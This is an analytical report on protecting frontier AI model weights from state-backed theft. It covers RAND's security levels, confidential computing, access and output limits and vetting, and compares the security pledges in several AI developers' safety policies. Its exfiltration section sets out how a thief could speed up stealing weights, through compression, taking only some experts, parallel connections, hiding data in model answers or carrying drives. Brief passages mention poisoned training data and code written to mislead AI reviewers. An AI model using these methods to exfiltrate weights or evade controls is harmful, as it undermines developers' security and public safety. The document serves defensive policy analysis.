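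Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to use them, and anyone who controls the machine can then copy them. Confidential computing moves the decryption into an isolated part of the processor, which keeps the key and runs only code that the company has approved. A dishonest administrator or a hacker who takes over the operating system then sees only encrypted data.

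RAND's experts agreed more on the value of confidential computing than on almost anything else, and RAND asks for it at SL4 "when available". In 2024 the versions for AI chips did not protect against an attacker with physical access. That gap remained in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chip makers still leave physical attacks out of their threat models, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's main processor for part of their protection. An attacker might also leak data by chaining several permitted operations, which current chips cannot prevent.

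An AI company cannot fix this alone, because chip designers have to add such features before a design goes to manufacture. The work takes years, so a company that asks late has to wait for a later generation of chips.

A cheaper protection is to give fewer people access to the weights, since most people who use a model never need it. RAND already suggests limits at SL3: 100 people with flexible but output-limited access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. At SL4, every request must also pass through simple, dedicated hardware that can carry questions and answers but cannot run arbitrary programs, so a hacker with a stolen password could question the model but not copy it.

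These limits most affect people who debug models or study how they work, because their tools need direct access to the weights. Changes to the code that guards the weights would be delayed at least 24 hours to give colleagues time to spot a malicious one. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless access was cut to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

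### Suppliers, staff and buildings

If a state can't break into a company, it can try to tamper with something the company installs. At SL4, RAND wants companies to audit the code inside their hardware and allow only software that passes a thorough review. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass, because each relies on many other packages. Companies would have to put great effort into securing these platforms or write their own. At SL5, the national security community would supply a short list of trusted hardware makers. Moving the supply chain to the United States would be safer still, but Thiergart thought there was no time to do it.

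Training data is also part of the supply chain, because an attacker can plant material in it that corrupts the model. Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies quarantine and screen all data from outside. They admit that the best available detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so meeting this part of the standard will require a research breakthrough.

Careful hiring does not guarantee that staff will never help a thief. RAND explains that a recruiter can hide which government they serve. The recruiter can pose as a campaigner for slowing AI down when approaching an employee who believes it is advancing too fast. Or they can ask for a small favour, such as copying one harmless file, and then threaten to report the employee for it. SL4 calls for people with direct access to the weights to undergo checks like those the US government applies to people who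 handle nuclear weapons. RAND also wants companies to vet their investors, who might press for access.

Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels. Every employee would fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances. Those at the top two levels would also sit for interviews, as would their referees. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can get to a government clearance, and they aren't sure it is enough.

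Thiergart raised three objections to using real clearances instead: they take too long for the AI industry, a very large share of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and the usual government practice of telling each person only what their task requires would reduce productivity too much. Strict vetting could therefore exclude some of the people who build the models as well as spies.

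A state can spy on computers without entering the building, because they leak radio signals and power fluctuations that can reveal what they are processing. The draft standard therefore calls for rooms built like those of US intelligence agencies, with no wireless devices and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. The racks that hold the most sensitive machines need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. At least two fully vetted people must also be present at all times.

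Such rooms are slow to build and hard to add to a finished data centre. They are also unpleasant to work in, and Thiergart doubted that frontier engineers would move to the desert to be near the machines.

### How long a theft would take

Model weights files are so large that a company can slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. The time needed to copy it out is the file's size divided by the speed of the connection.

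| Limit on outgoing data | Time to remove one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 10⁶ seconds, about 12 days |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days |
| RAND's SL5 limit, 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months |
| RAND's SL4 example, 5 per cent of the weights a year | 20 years |

An SL5 system has to meet the SL4 measures as well as its own. The SL5 limit is fixed at 50 gigabytes, while the SL4 limit shrinks with the model and is lower for models under 12 terabytes. The SL5 limit also covers everything that leaves the isolated network, including drives and paper, and several people have to approve each item.

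Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the limit in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. Slowing the theft also gives the company more time to catch it, and the model is older by the time the thief has all of it.

But the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output its users need, which is doubtful for a popular product. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that ChatGPT's answers already came to at least 100 billion bits a day in 2024, or 12.5 gigabytes. At that rate, the service sends out a terabyte of legitimate answers every 80 days. Under RAND's SL4 example, a one-terabyte model serving this traffic would use up its yearly output allowance in four days. The company would need about 90 installations to carry the traffic, each with its own copy of the weights to guard. Some of RAND's experts thought output limits were incredibly useful and barely affected legitimate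 users, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful.

A company can tolerate a limit much more easily when it uses the model only for its own research, because the output can stay inside the isolated network. The Task Force designed its standard mainly for this use.

A thief can shorten all these times by taking less data. Nevo pointed out that models work reasonably well when they keep only 4 of every 16 bits. The example already assumes 8 bits per parameter, so using 4 would halve the file and reduce the theft from 116 days to 58. Many frontier models are also partly made up of separate "experts", only some of which contribute to any one answer. If a thief with a narrow purpose could use an eighth of the model, as Nevo suggested, the 58 days would fall to about a week. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the experts usually share the rest of the network.

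A thief could speed up the theft as much by using several connections as by compressing the file. Four connections at 0.1 megabytes a second, each within its own limit, would carry the original terabyte out in 29 days, which is why RAND limits the total across all connections. A thief could also hide pieces of the file in the model's ordinary answers, which would still count towards the limit, but monitoring software might not detect them.

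A thief could bypass the network by carrying the weights out on a drive, since a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Under RAND's SL5 rules, any disc or drive that leaves the isolated network may hold at most a hundredth of the weights, or 10 gigabytes if the weights take up a terabyte.

No such limit protects the methods used to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that these insights can pass to a competitor in a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The study lists 44 ways to steal them and proposes a separate set of five security levels. A government with enough chips could use stolen methods to train a comparable model.

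### Draft standards and government help

The SL5 Task Force started in March 2025. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists AI company decision-makers, data-centre operators, chip providers and national security leaders as participants. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed to the draft, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it. The group wants companies to prepare early enough to activate SL5 within six months of deciding they need it.

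Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. Their draft covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and vetting. Besides their doubts about vetting and poisoned data, they don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with two encryption devices from different makers. According to MATS, a research training programme, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies.

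Companies would need governments' help with some of these protections. American agencies and their contractors can use encryption devices certified to a higher standard than those private companies can buy, and can order chips from factories in a trusted-supplier programme. In an essay for the think tank IFP, Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate a two-to-three-year programme to make such help available. The National Security Agency would help audit the companies' code. It would also join the military's cyber command and the CIA in quarterly test attacks on important AI systems, using methods that commercial testers cannot copy. Small secure data centres would come first and could house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-size ones would cost tens of billions of dollars.

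This is a request for government help that is not yet available. Nevo argues that companies won't pay for all the necessary security themselves, because the public would bear much of the harm from a theft and because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues gave top priority to a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, ahead of every technical measure on the list. Deterrence matters most if some attacks will succeed anyway. The study also recommends standards for what each security level requires and how to check compliance. In July 2026, a company that claimed to be at SL4 had no agreed test to pass. Several of the study's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security audits to AI companies and could profit from some of the recommendations, as the study discloses.

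Estimates of the time needed for SL5 vary, partly because they assume different amounts of effort. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the longest estimate, five years. In May 2025 Thiergart wanted American companies to have the option of SL5 within three years, but thought the work needed to happen in one or two. In March 2026 the Task Force's target was 2028 or 2029. That target assumes the slow work starts now, and Thiergart had already described the effort as about three years late.

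### AI that finds software flaws

RAND wrote its lists when finding a serious new software flaw took rare human skill. AI models can now find such flaws too. Thiergart mentions an early case from May 2025, when someone used OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day in Linux, the operating system on most servers. By July 2026, Gekker and colleagues were describing AI systems that, without specific training, had begun to find and exploit new flaws and to change tactics when a defence blocked them.

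This undermines one of RAND's basic assumptions. RAND asks for four independent layers of defence at SL4 and eight at SL5 because it expects stronger attackers to have more zero-days. If, for illustration, an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of breaking any one layer, the chance of breaking four independent layers is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If AI raises the chance for each layer to 30 per cent, the chance of breaking all four rises to about 1 in 120, so a system could slip from SL4 towards SL3 without any change to its defences. The company would then need eight layers to get back to roughly its old level of safety.

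Defenders can use the same models. RAND wants SL4 companies to employ people who can find important zero-days, and AI makes that work cheaper and faster. A company can search its own source code for flaws before an attacker gets in. The experts in the 2026 survey ranked research on AI that writes more secure code fifth in importance, though the ranking reflects their hopes rather than measured results.

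In the short run, attackers probably gain more than defenders. An attacker needs one working route, while a defender has to find the flaws, write the fixes, test them and install them everywhere. IFP says a leading AI company may have up to billions of lines of code to protect. Thiergart and colleagues warn of code written to mislead the AI models that review it. Anthropic's August 2026 admission about new chains of zero-days suggests that defenders had not caught up.

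The balance could shift toward defenders once a company has moved its weights into a small enclave. The code there is short and changes slowly, so AI tools could check it far more thoroughly and perhaps prove that parts of it behave as intended. That would leave few flaws for a thief to find with AI. AI therefore makes isolation more valuable, but it doesn't help much against an employee who takes a bribe.

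### What a company could reach alone

A company can reach SL3 on its own. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated, without inside figures, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work. Some were much further behind.

SL4 looks possible for a rich company without direct government help. Thiergart said only SL5 requires industry and government to work together, and RAND reached the same judgment in 2024. The company would still depend on chip makers for confidential computing that resists physical attack, and on cloud providers for a better service than their standard one. It would also need a security team of about 100 people with the power to veto products. RAND gives no timetable for SL4. For a company already at SL3, two to three years is a reasonable guess, given how long it takes to get chips and buildings ready,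 and it could take longer if the company refuses to slow its research.

A company probably cannot reach SL5 alone, however much it spends, because it lacks a government's powers to vet people and a government's knowledge of how other states attack. With a government's help, an optimistic date for reaching SL5 is 2028 or 2029.

Even then, nobody could be sure the system met the level. A company can show that it has installed a measure and that hired testers failed to break in, but it cannot easily test its defences against methods that a foreign intelligence service keeps secret, and RAND assumes such methods exist. A theft would prove that the defences were too weak, but the company might not discover it for years.

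## 2024 to 2026: the highest security levels in other developers' policies

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies when Anthropic's was at version 2.2. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all have one. Of these six, only Google DeepMind matches its highest security tier to a RAND level meant to stop attacks by governments, and it words that tier as a recommendation.

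### Google DeepMind: SL4, if everyone does it

Google DeepMind bases its policy on Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without precautions. The first version appeared in May 2024. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policies, summarises it as a set of protocols that already included security measures. Version 2.0, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in February 2025, added a recommended security level for each capability. It recommended SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, and the versions of September 2025 and April 2026 kept that recommendation.

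Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, applies SL4 to only one capability, the ability to "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost as the humans. This trigger comes late. "Any team" most naturally means every team, so a model that could replace nine teams in ten would not reach it. Nor would a model that could replace them all at three times the cost, although a government might be willing to pay that much.

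The next level down covers a model that has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Google DeepMind recommends only SL3 for such a model, the level RAND designed to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. It expects the speed-up to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. A stolen model would indeed arrive without the tools and habits that made it productive, but the tools are mostly software, and a state that has got far enough into the network to copy the weights may be able to copy the tools too. Another drawback, shared with Anthropic's AI R&D-5 threshold, is that Google could confirm only in hindsight that a model had reached this level.

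Google DeepMind does not recommend protection against states for any form of misuse. For models that help with weapons, hacking or large-scale manipulation, it recommends "Security level 2+", which it introduced in April 2026. This level takes SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. For biological and similar weapons, Google DeepMind argues that the people a model would help most have few or moderate resources, and so are unlikely to make a serious attempt to steal it.

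Google DeepMind's argument about hacking is more surprising. The company accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but judges that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because defenders could automate their own work and society could adapt after a theft. It is open about accepting this risk, but its argument depends on defenders adapting quickly. A state would get most of the value from a stolen model in the first months, before defenders had patched the flaws the model could find.

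Google DeepMind wants "exceptional security" for models that can fully automate AI research, even if it substantially slows innovation. It fears that someone who stole such a model and had enough computing power could soon build much stronger systems, possibly with catastrophic results. It recommends SL4 for these models and does not recommend SL5 for any capability. SL4 seems too low, because a model that could do all of Google's AI research would surely attract the top-priority operations that only SL5 is meant to stop.

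Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels without RAND's lists of measures, and says its security should be "generally aligned" with each level. This follows RAND's advice, but it leaves SL4 very loosely defined. According to a footnote, SL4 "may include" isolating the weights, strengthening data-centre security, hardening infrastructure and reducing the number of places an attacker could get in. Google DeepMind adds that it may choose the specific measures only when a model reaches the threshold. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it depends less on suppliers than Anthropic or OpenAI do, but it would still have to make decisions about chips and buildings years before it needed them.

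### "Recommend" and "will"

Google DeepMind uses the verb "recommend" for each security level and addresses its recommendations to the whole industry. It calls each level the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply". For SL4, it stresses that "this must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", and it believes that its recommendations will have limited social value otherwise.

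Suppose, for example, that three developers hold equally good models, and a state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing each one within a year. If the three attempts are independent, the state has about an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one. If one developer cuts its own risk to 5 per cent, the state's chance falls only to 76 per cent. If all three do, it falls to 14 per cent. A developer that alone pays for SL4 therefore bears the whole cost but reduces the risk to the public only a little.

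This calculation holds only while the models are equally good. If the careful developer's model is well ahead, the chance that the state gets the best model falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, whatever the rivals do. The first developer to automate AI research will probably be alone at that level for a while, and its security will matter a great deal during that time. The calculation is therefore a good argument for a law that binds every developer, but a much weaker one for the leading developer to wait.

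Google DeepMind uses the word "will" when it explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. A model that reaches one of the research thresholds will count as acceptable for further development or deployment if its security reaches the recommended level. This rule is stricter than the one for misuse safeguards, which apply only to external deployment. But Google DeepMind can also accept a model if it "otherwise" assesses the model's security as adequate, for instance because it matches the security of other developers' similar models, or because the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

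The example about matching other developers could make the recommendation ineffective. If three companies each have a model that automates AI research, and each protects it at SL2, then each matches the other two and could call its own security adequate. None would have to raise its security first. The rule would allow Google DeepMind to protect a model for which SL4 is recommended at whatever level its competitors had chosen, though the company is not obliged to reason this way and notes that its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels.

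Google DeepMind's policy has no explicit clause on what happens if security measures are late. A model fails the test for further development if it has neither the recommended security nor security that Google DeepMind judges adequate. This implies that development would stop, but the company does not promise to stop it, or to lock away or delete the weights. If a model at a threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

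Google DeepMind requires a formal assessment before a new model's first external deployment, so a model the company uses only for its own research might not get one. It partly makes up for this gap by monitoring how much its models speed up its own work and by setting alert thresholds meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level.

### OpenAI: High, Critical and the rule to halt

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, already included a condition for pausing development. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI could continue to develop a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. OpenAI also promised security suited to preventing theft of models that scored "high" or "critical" before safeguards, but did not specify which attackers that security should stop.

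Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm.

In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or automate the search for flaws worth exploiting. A Critical model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many important, well-protected systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

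A model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a better research scientist than any human, or if it makes AI progress five times faster than in 2024 for several months. OpenAI's example is advancing by one model generation in four weeks, which would have taken about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The speed test has the same weakness as Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI could confirm it only after several months of using the model. The research-scientist test is meant to give earlier warning, but superhuman research ability is much harder to measure than development time.

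For a High model, OpenAI requires a page or two of security practices, including layered defences, access only for people who need it, approval of critical changes by several people, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. The practices should protect against "external and internal adversaries" and align with common certifications such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, but OpenAI never mentions states in the list. The certifications concern how a company manages security and are not tied to stopping any particular class of attacker. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* rightly concludes that "it's impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these". A company that could stop only criminals and a company that could stop an intelligence agency might both truthfully report that they used multi-factor authentication and restricted access.

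OpenAI lists no controls for a Critical model. In all three areas, its policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. None of the other five developers has a rule this blunt about a standard it hasn't written yet. The rule directly addresses the problem Anthropic left open at ASL-4, which is what to do if the model arrives before the standard exists.

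Read alone, however, the rule would let OpenAI resume as soon as it had "specified" the standard in writing, even if the buildings and chips that the standard called for were years away. OpenAI closes most of this gap elsewhere in the framework, where it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm while a Critical model is still in development. But OpenAI decides what is sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI states that its leaders can also decide without the group. It does not have to publish the standard, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has met the condition for resuming.

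Like Anthropic's pause, the halt does not protect existing weights. They would remain under the security designed for High models until OpenAI built stronger protections.

OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. The last condition is better than Google DeepMind's test, under which matching the others can be enough. If every developer had to stay above the rest, they could not all settle at the same low level. But a developer with rivals at SL2 could still drop from SL4 to a slightly improved SL2, which a state could breach almost as easily as SL2 itself.

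### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It repeats the Critical definition for cybersecurity almost word for word, under the name Tier 3, but omits the instruction to halt. That instruction still applies because OpenAI continues to use the Preparedness Framework alongside the new document. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one set of controls to protect weights, including encryption, approval by several people, staff screening and restricted outgoing connections. The controls do not get stricter from one tier to the next, and OpenAI again names no state attacker.

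The rule became relevant on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated a model as Critical for the first time, on the cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI had already slowed parts of the model's development. Version 2 of the framework, which was still the published version, stated that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI appears not to have published the new version by early December.

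OpenAI also does not appear to have published a Critical security standard. It did strengthen the protection of the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions encryption and tighter access controls for checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights. These measures could well make theft by a state harder, but OpenAI does not say which attackers they are meant to stop. In September, it explained which dangers it must cover for a model like Astra. It listed malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, but not theft of the weights, although a thief could use the model without the safeguards against both dangers.

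OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release, so it must have believed it had met its own condition. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause to give the company time to develop further protections. On that reading, a pause followed by better protections is enough. The framework's stricter wording also required a specified standard for security controls, and the public cannot check what that standard was.

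### Four policies without a tier for states

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI do not promise security against state attackers in the policies that they published in 2025.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta stops developing a model that reaches its critical threshold and limits access to a small number of experts, but it protects the model from hacking and theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company could fairly describe much of the security needed against states as commercially impracticable. The threshold is also narrow. A model is critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons, and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the intended use. If a rival's model could enable the same scenario, Meta's might never count as critical. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and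 OpenAI put their allowances for what other developers do in separate clauses, whereas Meta built one into the definition of the threshold.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, comes closest to describing security fit for a state attacker without naming one. At its high level, Microsoft promises protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is close to RAND's SL3. At its critical level, it promises its strongest safeguards but admits that security practice has to mature before anyone can protect such models effectively. It expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights, which resemble RAND's measures for its upper levels. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

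Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework has a single tier. Once a model passes a critical threshold for weapons, hacking or automated AI research, Amazon promises security measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights, but does not say which attackers these must stop. It also promises not to deploy such a model without appropriate safeguards, but this does not clearly stop it from training the model further or using it internally while the weights are poorly protected.

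xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest about who is left out. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 it describes its security as sufficient to keep a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This is a statement about current security and not a deferred pledge, because no capability threshold would oblige xAI to add protection against states.

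### The policies compared

| Developer | Trigger for the top tier | Attacker covered | Security standard | Consequence clause | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Full automation of AI research at Google, at similar cost | Leading states' routine operations, through RAND's SL4 | SL4 recommended; specific measures open | No explicit halt; lower security can pass if judged adequate | 3.1, April 2026 |
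| OpenAI | Critical in weapons, cybersecurity or self-improvement | None named | None published | Halt further development until OpenAI specifies a standard | 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 |
| Meta | Model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | None named | What is feasible and commercially practicable | Stop development; restrict access to a few experts | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Critical risk in weapons, hacking or autonomy | None named at this tier | "Highest" safeguards, with examples | Pause development and deployment if the risk cannot be reduced enough | February 2025 |
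| Amazon | Critical threshold in weapons, hacking or AI research | None named | Measures against unauthorised access | No deployment without appropriate safeguards | February 2025 |
| xAI | None for stronger weight security | Non-state attackers only | Sufficient to prevent theft by them | None tied to weight security | August 2025 |

The same model could get very different treatment under these policies. If a model could find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems by itself, OpenAI would have to halt its development until the company had a Critical standard. Google DeepMind would recommend SL2+, which is not meant to stop a state. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had no formal threshold for hacking.

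A model that tripled the pace of AI progress but could not yet replace whole research teams would fall under different security levels at the three companies. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have called for at least ASL-4, since its threshold was roughly a doubling. Google DeepMind would recommend SL3. OpenAI's speed test requires a factor of five, so the model would remain at High unless OpenAI judged it a superhuman research scientist. A government trying to catch up in AI would presumably want this model badly, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI could protect it with security that they had never claimed would stop a government.

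### Which pledge is the most specific?

Ranked by how much an outsider could learn about protection from states, the order is Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

Google DeepMind's pledge is the most specific of the six because "Security level 4" refers to a public definition that specifies a class of attacker. Someone could test Google's systems against that definition and report that they fell short. But the pledge is far from the most binding, because the words "recommend", "generally aligned" and "otherwise assess" leave Google DeepMind free to disregard the result. Anthropic's May 2025 policy was similar in that it named state-level thieves but had no written standard for stopping them.

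OpenAI has more exact triggers than Google DeepMind and a much better consequence clause. Employees could hold their leaders to the instruction to "halt further development". OpenAI ranks second because nobody outside the company has seen what "a Critical standard" refers to, and because no part of the framework commits it to stopping a state attacker. If OpenAI published a Critical standard that required SL4 or SL5, it would rank first. It could do so in the announced rewrite of the framework, though the rewrite could equally remove the halt.

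Microsoft and Meta differ only slightly, and both promise to stop work in some circumstances. Microsoft gives examples of measures that would slow down even a capable intelligence service, while Meta limits its effort to what is "commercially practicable", from which an outsider can learn almost nothing about how secure its models will be. Amazon's term "unauthorized access" could cover any thief, but Amazon doesn't specify which ones it means, and the consequences it sets out apply only to deployment.

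xAI is last because it offers no state-level pledge to assess. Its wording is still more useful than Amazon's in one way. A reader of "motivated non-state actor" knows that xAI has not promised to keep governments out, whereas a reader of Amazon's policy could easily assume that it has.

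## February 2026: Anthropic turns the pledge into a recommendation for the whole industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the company's promise to protect its most capable future models from attacks by governments with a recommendation that all frontier developers do so. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It separately listed a smaller set of measures that it would take regardless of what other developers did.

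Anthropic also specified a level for this protection for the first time, recommending security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which is meant to stop most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies. ASL-4 had been barely defined since the 2023 sketch. The recommendation made Anthropic's standard clearer, but in the same document the company stopped promising to meet it.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

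Anthropic describes four thresholds in version 3.0. Two of them call for SL4.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | Security it recommends to every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use; policy proposals for detecting such threats early | Roughly SL4 |
| Automated research | "Moonshot" research projects on security; logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for problems; Risk Reports that an outsider reviews | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access |

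The weapons threshold replaces CBRN-4. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing make and use weapons far deadlier than Covid-19. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a "strong argument" that neither use of the developer's products nor theft of the model's weights will make a catastrophe from such weapons significantly more likely.

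Anthropic's own plan for this threshold seems to add no protection against theft of the model's weights. ASL-3 does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic. The extension to more kinds of use presumably concerns the filters that screen customers' questions and the model's answers, which a thief running a stolen copy would bypass. The policy proposals might help a government respond to an attack, but they don't make the weights harder to steal.

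Anthropic says it expects to meet its recommendations at the two other thresholds, which cover simpler weapons and sabotage by AI systems, but it does not say this about novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a two-part critique in his AI newsletter, infers that Anthropic presumably doesn't expect to meet the recommendations for which it omits this statement.

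The research threshold covers models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. Version 3.0 kept the AI R&D-5 standard of two years of progress in one year, though Anthropic later reworded both this threshold and the one for weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no group, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. It also recommends that they be able to withstand malicious insiders, including the chief executive. This is much more demanding than ASL-3, which does not cover any insider with access to the weights.

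The matching plan commits Anthropic to pay for and finish research into "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers". Anthropic could complete this research, find that the idea doesn't work, and have weights no safer than before. The logs are more directly useful, because they could help to catch an employee who copies files. Anthropic also expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but it could do so and still be vulnerable to a capable intelligence service, since its competitors are too.

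SL4 may be too low for the research threshold, as it is in Google DeepMind's policy, because a model this valuable would probably attract the operations that only SL5 is meant to stop. Anthropic's 2025 policy had at least allowed for a standard above ASL-4.

Hacking ability triggers nothing in either column. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that earlier versions kept it on a watch list, which Anthropic removed without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to see hacking as unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers. But a spy agency would want a model that finds software flaws even if the damage it could cause were well below that scale.

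### A level that depends on who has signed up

Anthropic qualifies its SL4 recommendation at both thresholds. It says developers should defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible system for enforcing Anthropic's safety recommendations. Actors inside such a system "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights".

If the United States and China agreed to such a system, with inspectors who could check both countries' AI projects, an American company could prepare for North Korea's best hackers instead of China's, which might take less security. The reasoning is that theft is dangerous mainly because the thief can use the model without safeguards. A thief who has to keep the same safeguards still gains an advantage over the victim but poses less danger to everyone else.

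Secrecy is the weak point, because a government could follow the rules at its known laboratories while running a stolen model at a hidden one. Inspectors can look for the chips and electricity that a large training run uses, but running a finished model takes far less of both. Developers therefore could not safely relax until a system could detect hidden use of stolen models, and an agreement that covered only companies would not restrain spy agencies.

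No such system exists, so the proviso currently exempts no one. The strongest plausible attackers include every major intelligence service, so under a strict reading, Anthropic's principle calls for more than SL4 today. Anthropic's use of "roughly" and "likely" allows that reading but doesn't require it.

### Whether a careless rival makes theft less harmful

Anthropic's main reason for the new structure is what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so the public should care about the total risk rather than one company's share.

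How well this applies to stolen weights depends on what the thief could get elsewhere. Suppose Anthropic's best model is six months ahead of anything a certain government has, so stealing it would save that government six months. If a rival company is two months behind Anthropic and guards its weights badly, the government could save four months by stealing the rival's model, and stealing Anthropic's would add only two. If the two companies' models were equally good, stealing Anthropic's too would add very little.

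A rival's conduct therefore affects the harm done by Anthropic's stolen weights, but only to the extent that the rival's model can replace Anthropic's. At the weapons threshold, a rival's model may be an almost complete replacement, because a team that wants one weapon needs only one model good enough to help. The argument is weakest for the first model to reach the research threshold, which is the one a government would most want to steal, because no rival has an equal model yet. Progress at that threshold also runs at twice the usual pace, so a two-month lead is worth about four months of ordinary progress.

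### Whether a lone pause helps the least careful

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build its protections while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not happened by February 2026 but says it wanted to prepare for it.

*Responsible scaling policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the fullest defence. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the writing of version 3.0. He stresses that the views are his own. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that he stands to gain financially from Anthropic's stock-market listing.

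Karnofsky thinks that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments into acting, because a company may be unable to show that its model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. He calls this a grey zone, and his example is Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3. More than nine months after it began, and after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the weapons risk was high. A company that stopped work in that position would appear to be raising a false alarm. He adds that the leading developer can most credibly propose an agreement to slow down, so a developer that drops back loses influence over any such agreement.

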